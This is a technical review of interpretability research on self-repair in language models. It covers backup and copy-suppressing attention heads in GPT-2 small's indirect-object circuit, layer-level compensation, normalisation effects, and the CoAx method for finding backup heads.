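None of these studies measured a copy-suppressing head while a model answered a question from several retrieved passages. Niu and colleagues avoided standard retrieval datasets because those datasets are hard to control, and Zheng and Shi left such settings to future work. The false contexts in *To Copy or Not to Copy* were single short sentences.

Results from short prompts may not hold for prompts with retrieved passages, because these passages often contain both the right answer and a wrong one, and the model can copy either. A head like L10H7 suppresses copied words whether or not they are true, so it could help or do harm, depending on which answer the model is copying more strongly.

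In the MisleadQA tests, true but misleading passages almost never changed the models' answers when the prompt also included the right passage. Stronger copying from the right passage could explain this without any suppression. Researchers could distinguish copying from suppression by measuring what individual late heads add to each answer's logit, with and without the right passage.

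## Removing the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

Researchers have measured individual later heads in GPT-2 small before and after removing the heads that copy a name, which the studies of larger models did not do. Wang and colleagues did this first. They removed the three heads that copy "Mary" in the IOI task, and to their surprise the model's logit difference fell by only 5%. Some later heads pushed "Mary" up more strongly than before, and the two suppressing heads reduced the logit difference less.

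### The circuit

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the task uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. They found the heads by working backwards. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that those depend on, and so on. In the order in which the model runs them, the heads do the following:

- At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads detect the repetition by another route, through the word after the first "John", and rely on two previous token heads to do so.
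- At the last token, four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
- Three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
- Two negative name mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.
- Eight backup name mover heads matter mainly once the name movers are gone.

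The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name "John" and one for the position of its first mention. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fitted a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name and −1 if it belongs to "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

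To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers passed many names through each head's output-value matrix and looked at the five tokens it raised most. These included the name itself more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the matrix, the negative heads scored 98%, compared with an average of 12%. In this task the negative heads mostly suppress the correct name, although *ObserverBench* (2026), which uses this circuit as a test case, describes them as suppressing the competing name.

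### Removing the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three known ones together, which produced the 5% drop. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the same three heads to zero on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, so the result doesn't depend on one method of ablation.

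Wang and colleagues then remeasured every head's direct effect with the name movers removed. The negative heads did less harm, and L10H7 helped slightly. Several heads that had contributed a little before were now the main contributors. Some of these were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

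The threshold applied to a head's effect after the removal, so a head that contributed just as much beforehand could qualify. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested directly for an increase. On 1,000 prompts, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people and measured how much the logit difference fell, both in the intact model and with the name movers' outputs also replaced. The table combines their results with Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the heads.

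| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Increase in the head's importance after the name movers' removal |
|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | 0.02 at most |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.02 at most |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.02 at most |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.10 |
| L10H2 | Copies "Mary" and "John" equally | 0.26 |
| L11H9 | Copies "Mary" and "John" equally | 0.07 |
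| L11H2 | Prefers to copy "John" | 0.60 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | Not reported |

The heads that look most like name movers are mostly not the ones that become more important when the name movers are removed. L11H2's importance changes the most. Removing it raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone.

For L9H0, this result follows from the architecture alone. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so L9H0 and L9H7 can't read what L9H6 or L9H9 writes, or what L10H0 writes a layer later. Removing these name movers therefore can't change the output of either head. It can only change how much that output affects the prediction, through the final normalisation or later MLPs. The two heads may help keep "Mary" ahead after the removal, but they can't be responding to it.

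L10H1 and L10H10 could respond to the two name movers in layer 9, so their results are more surprising. They don't quite contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing a head with all later heads free to react. L10H10's direct effect can grow while the effect of removing it stays the same, if heads in layer 11 make up for its loss when it is removed as well.

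Wang and colleagues describe L9H7 inconsistently. In the main text, they say that one backup head copies the second "John", but in the appendix they say that L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The appendix is more plausible, because a head that copied "John" would reduce the logit difference, and they were selecting heads that increase it.

Later papers also count the backup heads differently. Gong and colleagues score a search method against the original eight. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which varies the name movers' signal by degrees, includes a ninth, L11H6. It attributes the label to Wang and colleagues, but their list doesn't contain that head. A disagreement over one head isn't very important given how the list came about, but it means that a method's success at "finding the backup heads" depends partly on where someone set a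 threshold.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup arises from dropout. Pythia's suppressing heads formed without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for all self-repair of this kind. It could still explain why some heads in GPT-2 small take over the copying.

### Testing whether a circuit is complete

The knockout changed how Wang and colleagues judged their explanation. The obvious test of a circuit, which they call faithfulness, is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the circuit still does the task. Their 26 heads did reasonably well, with a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. But a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so it looks better if faithfulness is the only test.

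They therefore added a second test, completeness. The circuit should match the full model even after someone removes the same heads from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit and K is any set of heads in the circuit. If K is the three name movers, the full model still scores about 3.4 without them. A circuit with no backup heads scores much lower, because it has lost its main way of raising the logit for "Mary". The gap between the two scores shows that the circuit is missing the backup heads.

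There are too many possible sets of heads to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The full circuit did well on the first two kinds, while the simpler circuit did badly. Both failed by similar amounts on the third, where the full circuit's gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the worst sets combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers couldn't interpret these sets. Evidently, removing some heads affects the model in ways that the 26-head circuit doesn't capture.

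Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is working, but subtract 1.08 when it isn't, pushing the model towards "John".

Wang and colleagues' third test, minimality, asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A backup head would fail if they removed it alone, so they first removed other heads that might hide its contribution. For most of the backup heads, this meant removing the name movers and then one backup head after another, with everything outside the circuit already ablated:

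| Head removed, in addition to those above | Logit difference of the remaining circuit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| L9H9 (name mover) | 2.26 |
| L10H0 (name mover) | 1.91 |
| L9H6 (name mover) | 2.11 |
| L10H10 (backup) | 1.88 |
| L10H6 (backup) | 1.65 |
| L10H2 (backup) | 1.49 |
| L10H1 (backup) | 1.37 |
| L11H2 (backup) | 0.95 |
| L9H7 (backup) | 0.81 |

The starting value of 2.62 is lower than the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness result, and the reason is unclear. In the table, removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.51, and then removing six backup heads lowers it by another 1.30. Removing L9H6, the last of the name movers to be removed, even raises the logit difference. Heads removed later have fewer others left to compensate for them, so a different order would probably divide the same total loss quite differently. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish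 that the backup heads matter more than the name movers.

### Dividing up the repair

Wang and colleagues noticed that the negative heads did less harm after the knockout but didn't say how much of the recovery this explained. McDougall and colleagues measured it. For each later head c, they took its direct contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, x_c, and its contribution after the removal of the name movers, y_c. The head's share of the repair is its own change divided by the total change:

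share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

For example, if the later heads' combined contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the total repair would be 2. A negative head whose contribution went from −1.0 to −0.4 would account for 0.6 of that, or 30%, although it would still lower the logit difference after the removal.

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the net change in the later heads. The remaining 61% comes from all the other later heads, not just the eight backup heads. Any head whose contribution fell makes the total smaller and the other heads' shares larger. The paper's text describes removing all three name movers, while a caption mentions only the two in layer 9. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for L10H7, which is in the same layer as the third name mover, L10H0, and so can't respond to its removal.

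To show that the 39% comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input that the two negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. In the intact model, both negative heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, L10H7 attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to the first "John", and L11H10 less than 0.001 more. Nearly all of this preference therefore comes from the name movers.

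Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results fit this. When they disabled L8H6, an S-inhibition head, the harm done by L10H7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm done by L11H10 fell from 0.83 to 0.41. Without L8H6, the name movers should attend less to "Mary" and copy it less, so the negative heads have less to suppress.

Wang and colleagues found that L10H7's contribution became positive, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing L10H7 after the name movers lowered the score by 0.27. If the head had only stopped suppressing "Mary", its contribution should have risen no higher than zero. The likely explanation is that the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". L10H7 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it would raise the score if it now suppressed "John" slightly more than "Mary". Confirming this would require reporting the two logits separately.

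### Why opposite reactions have the same result

The backup heads reach the same result from the other direction. In McDougall and colleagues' account, a name mover that copies "Mary" causes negative heads to attend to "Mary" more and backup heads to attend to it less. As a simplification, treat a head's contribution to the logit of "Mary" as the product of two numbers:

contribution = w · A

A is the head's attention to "Mary", and w is the effect on the logit per unit of attention. The weights fix w, which is negative for a negative head and positive for a backup head. Removing the name movers changes only A, so the contribution changes by w · ΔA:

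| | w | Attention to "Mary" after the removal | Change in the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Negative | Falls | Rises |
| Backup head | Positive | Rises | Rises |

In an invented example, a negative head has w = −4 and its attention falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so its contribution rises from −2.0 to −0.4, a gain of 1.6. A backup head has w = 4 and its attention rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so its contribution rises from 0.4 to 1.6, a gain of 1.2. Both gains are self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense, but only the backup head supplies "Mary".

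Less suppression helps the model output "Mary" only if some other component is still raising that name's logit. If a researcher removed every head that copies "Mary", including the backups, the negative heads would have nothing to suppress, but no head would be left to copy the name. Backup heads can keep "Mary" ahead by themselves if they are strong enough.

McDougall and colleagues found the contrast in the weights, without ablating anything. For each of the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended to that name. They used the result as the query of a later head and ranked the 141 names by how strongly that head would attend to them. The copied name's median rank was closer to 1 for negative heads, which means they attend strongly to the name that the name mover copied, and closer to 141 for backup heads, which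 means they avoid it.

In the intact model, the name movers make the backup heads attend less to "Mary", so removing the name movers increases that attention. Neither kind of head needs to detect damage, because each responds to its ordinary input.

### What the backup heads respond to

Tests by McDougall and colleagues suggest that most of the backup heads do not react to the raised logit of "Mary" by attending to the name less when the model already predicts it. Such a reaction would be the mirror image of copy suppression.

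For the test, they split a name mover's output v as they had when studying L10H7's attention:

v = v_along + v_rest

v_along is the part along the unembedding direction of "Mary", and v_rest is the perpendicular part. The researchers removed one part or the other from the outputs of the name movers and fed the resulting change into the queries of the later heads. They made the same edit to L10H7's output, because L10H7 and L11H10 partly compensate for each other, and they froze the normalisation so that rescaling couldn't affect the result.

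Deleting v_along barely changed most backup heads' contribution to the logit difference. If these heads were responding to the prediction of "Mary", the deletion should have increased their contribution, much as removing the name movers does. Whatever normally limits their contribution must therefore be mainly in v_rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers added L9H9's output to a later head's query at different strengths, using the whole output, v_along alone or v_rest alone. The negative heads attended to "Mary" more as any of the three grew stronger. The backup heads' attention didn't fall as the signal grew when the researchers added only v_along, although one would expect it to.

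The unembedding direction therefore matters for the negative heads but is only part of their input. This agrees with the earlier finding that v_rest contributes slightly more than v_along to L10H7's preference for "Mary". The direction seems to hardly matter for the backup heads. A researcher who saw a high score for "Mary" in the model's prediction just before layer 10 could roughly guess what L10H7 would do, but not what the backup heads would do.

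The weight analysis used only names, with no information about their positions in a sentence, and the backup heads still avoided the name that the name mover had copied. So v_rest can apparently identify the name without using the direction that raises its logit. It might also carry a position, since the S-inhibition heads in the same circuit rely mostly on position.

Wang and colleagues' method for separating the two S-inhibition signals could test whether the signal from the name movers to the backup heads carries a name or a position. One could take the name movers' output from a sentence in which "Mary" and "John" have swapped places, or from one with a different name in the same place, and feed it only into the backup heads' queries. The signal carries the name if the backup heads then attend less to "Mary" wherever it stands, and the position if they attend less to the old position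 whichever name is there.

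## Self-repair on ordinary text and in factual recall

Researchers found GPT-2 small's backup heads in a single artificial task. Two later studies measured self-repair more widely. One removed whole layers while a model recalled facts, and the other removed single heads on ordinary text. Both found that the rest of the model usually makes up for part of the loss, and that other attention heads taking over is only one reason.

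### Removing whole layers in factual recall

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's original top prediction.

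For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the drop and the direct effect were only weakly correlated.

The researchers then compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the removal. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers' effects barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal.

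McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show the extreme form of both reactions. A later component either cancels the earlier one's contribution completely, which they call erasure, or takes over by supplying the same contribution once the earlier one is missing. Removing the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Under erasure, this is because the component never had any net effect, but under takeover it normally supplies all of the output.

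McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation by adding up the changes in all later layers' direct effects and comparing the sum with the direct effect lost by removing a layer. When they removed a middle layer, later layers reacted most strongly and restored about 70% of the loss. On average, compensation was incomplete for every attention layer past layer 13.

The relation was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss it restores. For example, compensation that always restored exactly half of the loss would explain 100% of the variance.

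When the removed layer was early, later attention layers did more of the compensating. When layer 22 was removed, the MLPs mattered more, and when layer 23 was removed, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the token less. So the most predictable compensation in the study involves hardly any takeover by other heads. The rise in attention layer 20 is a total over all its heads, so it could include suppressing heads that became weaker.

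DeepMind trained this model without any form of dropout, which is further evidence against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes backup. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training may occasionally break a component, which would make redundancy useful during training even if the finished model never needs it. They call this a conjecture and didn't test it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

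Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data, and measured the logit of the actual next token. For many heads, this logit fell on average by less than the head's direct effect. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B.

Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so the researchers also looked separately at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, self-repair partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, though the amount of repair varied widely between heads of the same model.

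Self-repair differed even more between tokens. Across 5,000 tokens, Pythia-410M's L22H11 and L20H6 showed repair on average, but the amount ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. When repair exceeded the direct effect, removing a head that had favoured the right token made the model favour that token more. L20H14 sometimes had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how the logit changed when the head was removed. A researcher therefore can't use a head's average repair to correct an ablation result on a single prompt.

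Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which needs a separate explanation because no head or MLP receives their output. Pythia models run the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head.

### How normalisation offsets a removal

When an ablation lowers the final LayerNorm's scale from S to S′, every remaining contribution to the logit grows. If nothing else reacts, subtracting ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect, from Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change in the logit leaves

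self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the logit that would remain if the scale had stayed the same. This logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so a small change in scale can offset much of the loss. If the logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5, and a scale that is 5% smaller brings the logit back to 10. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could shorten the residual stream by about 5%.

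How much the stream shrinks depends on how far the head agrees with everything else. If h is the head's output and q is the rest of the stream, the squared length of the intact stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2 q · h + |h|²

Setting h to zero leaves |q|², so the stream shrinks unless h opposes the rest of the stream so strongly that the negative middle term outweighs |h|². For a head that strongly favours the right token, the middle term is usually positive, which makes the shrinkage larger.

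Resample ablation replaces h with another output, h′, which has its own length. If h and h′ are equally long, the stream shrinks only if h was more aligned with the rest of the stream than h′ is. Mean ablation should fall in between, because outputs partly cancel when averaged, so their mean tends to be short.

The measurements for L11H2 in Pythia-160M follow this order. On the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio S/S′ exceeded one in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

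### How much repair comes from normalisation

Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in later heads' and MLPs' direct effects from the total repair and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They estimated that, in many layers of most models, this remainder is typically roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on that head's top 2% of tokens.

The paper also describes the figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 and the total repair is 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

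The number also depends on how the researchers handled extreme values. They counted any token below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%, so two tokens at 60% and −60% would average 30% instead of zero. Rushing and Nanda treat the estimate as a sign that the effect is real and sizeable, and warn against reading it as a precise share.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a check that doesn't rely on such clipping. They subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 small's final residual stream and compared the change in the logit with and without recalculating the LayerNorm scale. The two results differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Holding the scale fixed, as is standard when calculating direct effects, therefore changes the results considerably in this model.

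Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to run with constant scales, which raised their loss only slightly. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the discrepancy is zero by construction. Repeating the head ablations on these models would show how much self-repair remains when normalisation can't contribute.

An October 2026 audit by Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller figure, at most 4.5%, but it measured a different quantity on a different task. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers took one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict and replaced their values with values taken from, or extrapolated towards, a statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much a single later neuron's support for the right verdict changed. The audit covered 50 pairs of statements in each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

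If only the scale had changed, the later neuron's contribution E would simply have been multiplied by S/S′:

change due to normalisation = (S/S′ − 1) · E

In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08, a change of 6.94. The ratio S/S′ was 0.890, so normalisation accounts for about 0.31 of the change, or 4.5%. This was the largest share in the audit, and it came from pushing the earlier neurons far past their values on the opposite statement. With an ordinary swap, no share exceeded 0.6%. In half the cases, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. It also can't turn a negative contribution positive, since S/S′ is always positive.

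The 4.5% and the 30% are compatible because the same factor multiplies one neuron's contribution in Ahmad and colleagues' calculation and the token's whole remaining logit in Rushing and Nanda's. A factor of 1.02 would change a contribution of −1 by only 0.02, but would add about 0.2 to a logit of 10. The interventions also differ, since swapping in an opposite value doesn't delete anything and can lengthen the residual stream, as it did for true statements in Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments which delete a component still need to control for normalisation.

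### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced McGrath and colleagues' MLP reaction to individual neurons. Like a suppressing head, a neuron that subtracts from a token's logit in response to an earlier head subtracts less once that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It occurs only if the head's output causes the subtraction. If an earlier component drives both the head and the neuron, removing the head leaves the subtraction in place.

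In Pythia-160M, researchers removed L10H11, just before the final MLP layer, and selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the neuron's erasure.

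Picking the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that started out negative, so a negative starting value alone is weak evidence. McGrath and colleagues' result complements this evidence because they saw whole MLP layers become less negative without first selecting neurons by how much they changed.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair, but they vary from token to token. When L30H8 was removed from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

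Other neurons in the layer also change. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out. Because some neurons make the prediction worse, the most helpful ones can together contribute more repair than the layer as a whole.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared these sources of repair in six Pythia models on the IOI task. In each model, they zeroed or weakened enough copying heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference over 2,000 prompts.

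| Model | Direct contribution lost | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs | Restored by normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
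| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

Removing the copying heads slightly raised the logit difference in the three smaller models. In the three larger ones, it lowered the logit difference by between 54% and 68% of the heads' direct contribution. Ablation therefore understated that contribution much less in the larger models, at least on this task.

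Normalisation offset between 1% and 15% of the loss, less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The difference may be partly due to the score, because rescaling restores a fraction of whatever is left, and the gap between two names in these models is only about four or five logits, often less than the right token's own logit.

In the table, the release of suppression restored most of the loss in the 410M model but almost nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where the recovery came from other heads, so the decline isn't smooth. Gupta and colleagues counted two suppressing heads in every model, and any further ones would fall under "other heads". The table could therefore understate the release of suppression in larger models if they spread suppression across more heads, as McDougall and colleagues suspected.

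Backup can also be active when its net effect is small. In the 12B model, other heads restored only 0.071 on balance. Yet when the researchers held 34 of the most helpful heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.297. Other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel most of the help, but Gupta and colleagues left that for future work.

### Iterative inference

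Self-repair is odd because models never lose components in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and many components reduce its remaining error. If a head that would have copied "Mary" is missing, the stream still contains signs that a name needs copying, and a later head can act on them without being a dedicated backup.

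The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this description fairly well. On ordinary text, they sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also began copying names in the IOI task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This change amounts to zeroing every head and MLP in between, including the name movers, so the test is close to the original knockout experiment and adds only limited support.

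They also found heads that respond to their own output. The more of L21H1's output they added back into its input in GPT-2 Medium, the more the head's direct effect fell. The output may include a signal that reduces the head's activity. But adding a large vector also shrinks everything else in the head's normalised input, which could weaken the head without any such signal. Some other heads became stronger under the same treatment, so this shrinking can't fully explain the results.

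Two papers support the idea that layers gradually refine a model's prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model mostly adjust the predicted distribution in small steps and have little influence on later layers' computations. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that repeating a range of layers in already trained models improved accuracy modestly but consistently, as one would expect if those layers refine a guess.

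Gradual refinement isn't enough to produce self-repair, though, because each layer could add a small improvement independently and never react to a missing one. The finding that later layers influence one another only a little fits independent improvements at least as well. Later heads or MLPs repair a loss only if they add more, or subtract less, when an earlier contribution is gone.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a dependence between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down in Llama 3.1 8B, the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed that output from the next layer's input, the next layer often added the missing direction instead of opposing it, most clearly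 in early layers.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this interpretation. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern, so their interpretation can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The iterative inference hypothesis also has exceptions. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Other tasks depend on several heads acting in a fixed order, as when S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and a later layer can't easily redo them. Iterative inference is therefore most plausible for simple late steps like copying a name, where several heads can do the same job from the same information.

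## Finding backup heads by removing the copying heads first

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup heads by removing the three name movers and then measuring every other head again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general search method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. To show why removing heads one at a time isn't enough, they removed the name movers together, the eight backup heads together, or all eleven. The logit difference was 2.57 before any removal, and they compared its drop in each case with the sum of the drops from removing the same heads individually.

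| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads does little damage because the other group compensates. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of heads the combined damage was about equal to the sum. Adding up the effects of removing heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the combined effect of these eleven heads by about half.

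### Why a backup head can look irrelevant

Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary". A backup head adds whatever is missing from that 3, so it adds nothing while the copying head works. A third head never adds anything. In the intact model, the backup and the third head both output zero, so removing either one changes nothing. Their gradients can also match, because a small change to either output can raise the logit of "Mary" by the same amount. They differ only after the copying head is removed, when the backup adds 3 and the third head still adds nothing.

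Gong and colleagues use a case like this to prove that some backup heads can't be identified from a head's output, its gradient and the effect of removing only that head. The backup head and the irrelevant head have the same three measurements, so any score based on them gives both heads the same value.

The proof applies only to a backup head that is completely silent in the intact model. GPT-2 small's backup heads together add 0.57 to the logit difference before any heads are removed, so the proof doesn't cover them. Ahmad and colleagues also dispute that such heads are dormant. The proof also leaves out other evidence from the intact model, such as where a head attends.

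### The score

CoAx measures how much more a head matters once the copying heads are gone:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u when the copying heads are absent) − E(effect of removing u when they are present)

Here u is the head under test, its effect is the change in all the model's logits, and E measures the size of that change. Irrelevant heads score zero, as do important heads whose effect stays the same. A backup head should score above zero.

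The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and save the logits.
2. Remove each candidate head by itself and measure the size of the change.
3. Remove all the copying heads together and save the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the copying heads still absent, remove each candidate in turn and measure the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

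Excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, so the search takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set. It needs no gradients, and it took seconds to minutes on one GPU for the models that Gong and colleagues tested.

To measure size, they use a weighting based on Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. If v_t is the change in the logit of token t, and p(t) is the intact model's probability for that token, then

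E(v) = average over prompts of Σ_t p(t) · (v_t − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. A removal that lowers every logit by 1 has a size of zero, because it leaves all the probabilities as they were. If "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 50% and a removal lowers only "Mary" by 1, the size is 0.25. Changes to tokens that the model would almost never output count for very little.

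Researchers can use this measure without knowing which name is right, but it doesn't show whether a head helps or harms that name. A head that becomes more harmful can therefore score as highly as a real backup.

Squaring the effects before comparing them favours heads that already had a large effect. A rise from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the square by 0.44, while a rise from 0 to 0.5 increases it by only 0.25. This probably explains why the top eight heads on the CoAx list were not especially dormant. With the name movers in place, removing one of these eight lowered the logit difference by 0.112 on average, compared with 0.046 for the documented backup heads. With the name movers removed, the figures were 0.136 and 0.102.

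### Interactions with several copying heads

Two heads interact if removing both does more or less damage than the separate removals added together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing L10H2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 when the name movers are present and by 0.31 when they are absent. The gap of 0.26 is the interaction between L10H2 and the name movers as a group.

This group effect can come from several smaller interactions. L10H2 could interact with each of the three name movers separately, with any two jointly, or with all three at once, which makes seven possible terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect after the removal equals the sum of these seven terms.

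Testing heads in pairs would miss a backup head that starts working only when all three name movers are removed, because it has no interaction with any one or two of them. CoAx captures the total interaction without measuring every combination, but it can't show which of the name movers the head was backing up.

### Recovering the eight documented heads

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight backup heads from the original IOI study above the other 133 candidates. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random head from the eight ranks above a random head from the 133. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

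| Method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, removing each head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* (an estimate from gradients) | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Estimate from gradients | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| CoAx | Both, subtracted | 0.941 |
| Size of effect | Both, as a ratio | 0.984 |
| Direct effect on the two names | Both, subtracted | 0.971 |

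Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after removing the copying heads. Measuring effects only after the removal also picks out heads that already mattered before it, and subtracting their earlier effect corrects for this. The Fisher weighting contributes less, since ordinary squared differences in the logits already reach 0.905. A version of AtP* that makes the same before-and-after comparison reaches 0.938.

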